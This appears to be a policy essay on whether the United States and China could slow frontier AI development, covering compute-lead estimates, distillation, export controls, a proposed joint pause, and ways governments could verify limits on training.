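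Scott Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to the prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted them to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", but he promised no slowdown. In September Trump had said he was reluctant even to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

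Beijing reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese side called his plan a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global rule-making.

Amodei had paired his plan with a demand for strict limits on chip exports to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. China's reaction therefore shows that it rejects a slowdown designed to keep it behind, but it is weaker evidence of how China would respond to an offer on equal terms, which the United States has not made.

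### How much the United States could hold back

The United States can slow down alone without falling behind for only about as long as its lead. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds roughly two months to that gap, because American companies often delay releasing their strongest models.

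Part of China's progress depends on American progress. Chinese companies train their models on answers from American models, a technique called distillation, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. This advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation shortens the lead by about six and a half months.

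These estimates give a rough idea of how much restraint would shorten American companies' lead. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so if that is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. If the companies halved the computing power they use to improve their models, they would lose about three months of their lead. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for this purpose. Capping that share at 15 per cent would reduce it by a factor of slightly more than four and shorten the lead by about seven months.

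How much of its lead the United States would keep after a seven-month delay depends on how much Chinese companies can copy from American ones. The delay would use up almost all of today's lead. If Chinese companies could not copy, the United States would have a 13-month lead and would keep about six months of it. The real result would probably fall in between, since slower American progress would also give Chinese companies less to copy. On these figures, the United States could slow down by a few months without much danger of losing its lead, but not by the year or two that Amodei wants unless copying became much harder.

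If China slowed down as well, the American lead would no longer limit how much the United States could slow down. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers surveyed, and China 15 per cent. The survey covers only part of the world's total. If the shares are still similar, the two countries dominate AI computing even more than the United States and Russia dominate nuclear weapons. Many countries share the remaining tenth, and most of them rely on American chips, so the United States could threaten to cut off the supply to any that tried to race ahead.

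The AI Futures Project proposes a joint pause of this kind in *AI 2040: Plan A*. The two countries would stop frontier development for a couple of years, with elaborate measures against cheating, while people kept using existing models. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest, but notes that existing models could support years of economic growth during the pause.

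### Would China take the lead?

The usual objection to American restraint is that China would keep going and overtake the United States. Amodei shares some of this fear and considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In February 2025 he said that if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down for safety. He hoped, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, to build a two-year lead through export controls and then use part of it to work on safeguards, but the actual lead is less than a year.

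ChinaTalk replies that the objection treats the two countries as if they advanced independently. If Chinese companies gain about six months by learning from American models, and American companies hold back each new model for six months of extra testing, the Chinese companies have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the balance might hardly change. But such a delay would only postpone release, and capabilities inside American companies would keep growing.

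The drafting argument also gets weaker as American companies protect their models better. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the reduction lasts, the United States will have a longer lead to use for a slowdown, but slowing down will hold China back less. Chinese companies may find ways around the safeguards, especially in programming, where users can see much of what a model does even if its reasoning is hidden.

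Lifland and his colleagues draw a different conclusion from the short lead. They think making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than the United States could slow down alone, so it needs an agreement with China. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

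Such a pause would be as easy to end as Gorbachev's test moratorium. A country with 16 times its rival's computing power could quickly pull ahead again, so Chinese officials might not see the pause as much of a sacrifice. But it would be a stronger signal than Anthropic's delay, because a government that wanted to dominate the world through AI would be unlikely to stop while it was winning. The risk of losing a few months is also easier to accept if Lifland is right that a hasty victory could be a disaster for everyone, including the winner.

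Chip export controls make American restraint safer but Chinese cooperation less likely. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November it also began requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). IFP's 16-to-1 ratio includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the new rule could widen the gap.

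In the race model, a leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Controls increase the lead, which lets American companies be more careful, but they may also increase enmity. If they increased the lead by half and doubled the enmity, the race would become more dangerous. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objects on commercial grounds that controls push China to develop its own chips. If he is right, the lead they provide will shrink over time.

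The chip controls also resemble the American shipyards of 1921, because China may expect to lose a race while it is short of chips. But Japan got a freeze on nearby bases in return for accepting a smaller navy. A similar trade today would relax some chip controls in exchange for limits on Chinese training that the United States could check. Amodei opposes loosening the controls, with good reason while no such checks exist, since extra chips would help China more if it cheated. But keeping the controls also means that the American proposals closest to official policy offer China little except greater safety while it remains in second place.

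### Counting chips and counting missiles

Satellites can find large data centres about as easily as missile silos, because data centres are huge buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. But satellite images don't show what is inside either one. Inspectors can open a missile and count its warheads, but looking at chips doesn't show what they are used for, since the same chips can serve customers and train a new model on the same day. In this respect, a limit on training is closer to the ban on biological weapons, which depends on what a laboratory is for, than to a limit on warheads.

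Larsen and Dean would address this by having each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They admit that the line is hard to draw because research can improve both safety and capabilities, and they would count such work as capabilities research. Anthropic's evaluators could perform some of these checks now, but METR's report shows that a company may give inspectors its data and still refuse to let anyone else see it, so rivals have to trust the inspectors.

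That trust would be harder to find between governments. Yonadav Shavit proposed a technical alternative in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a protected snapshot of the model they were working on, which an inspector could later retrieve. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it produced the snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could quietly collect large numbers of them. Inspectors would not have to learn the developer's commercial secrets. The snapshots resemble the protected attack records that Gubrud and Altmann suggested for autonomous weapons, but a frontier training run is much harder to hide than a setting on a drone because it needs thousands of chips in one or a few places.

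Chips are also easier to track than software because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Chip Security Act, one of the three export-control bills that Amodei supports, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. Congress wants to use this technology to stop smuggling to China, but a treaty could use it too. China would be more willing to accept location tracking if America's own chips were also tracked.

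The tighter the limit, the more a country gains by hiding a data centre. Suppose two countries have 100 units of computing power each and agree to use no more than 15 per cent to improve their models. The honest one uses 15 units. The other hides 10 units and declares 90, so it can use 13.5 openly and all 10 in secret, for a total of 23.5. That is 57 per cent more than its rival, or a gain of about two months by the earlier conversion. Without a cap, hiding the same 10 units would give it no extra computing power. A country with a seven-month lead could tolerate a rival gaining two months, but the advantage could grow quickly if AI was doing most of the research.

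A missile count also stays meaningful for longer than a measure of computing power. As researchers find more efficient methods, the same number of chips can train a more capable model, so negotiators would have to keep lowering a limit on computing power to stop capabilities from rising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest that governments measure capabilities directly and adjust the limits to match. Each government would then have to test the other's unreleased models, or trust someone who had tested them.

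A complete halt to training would be simpler to check than a partial one. Inspectors would only have to determine whether anyone was using the chips for anything besides serving customers, without deciding which research was acceptable. It is also the limit that the US and Chinese governments and Anthropic are least willing to accept.
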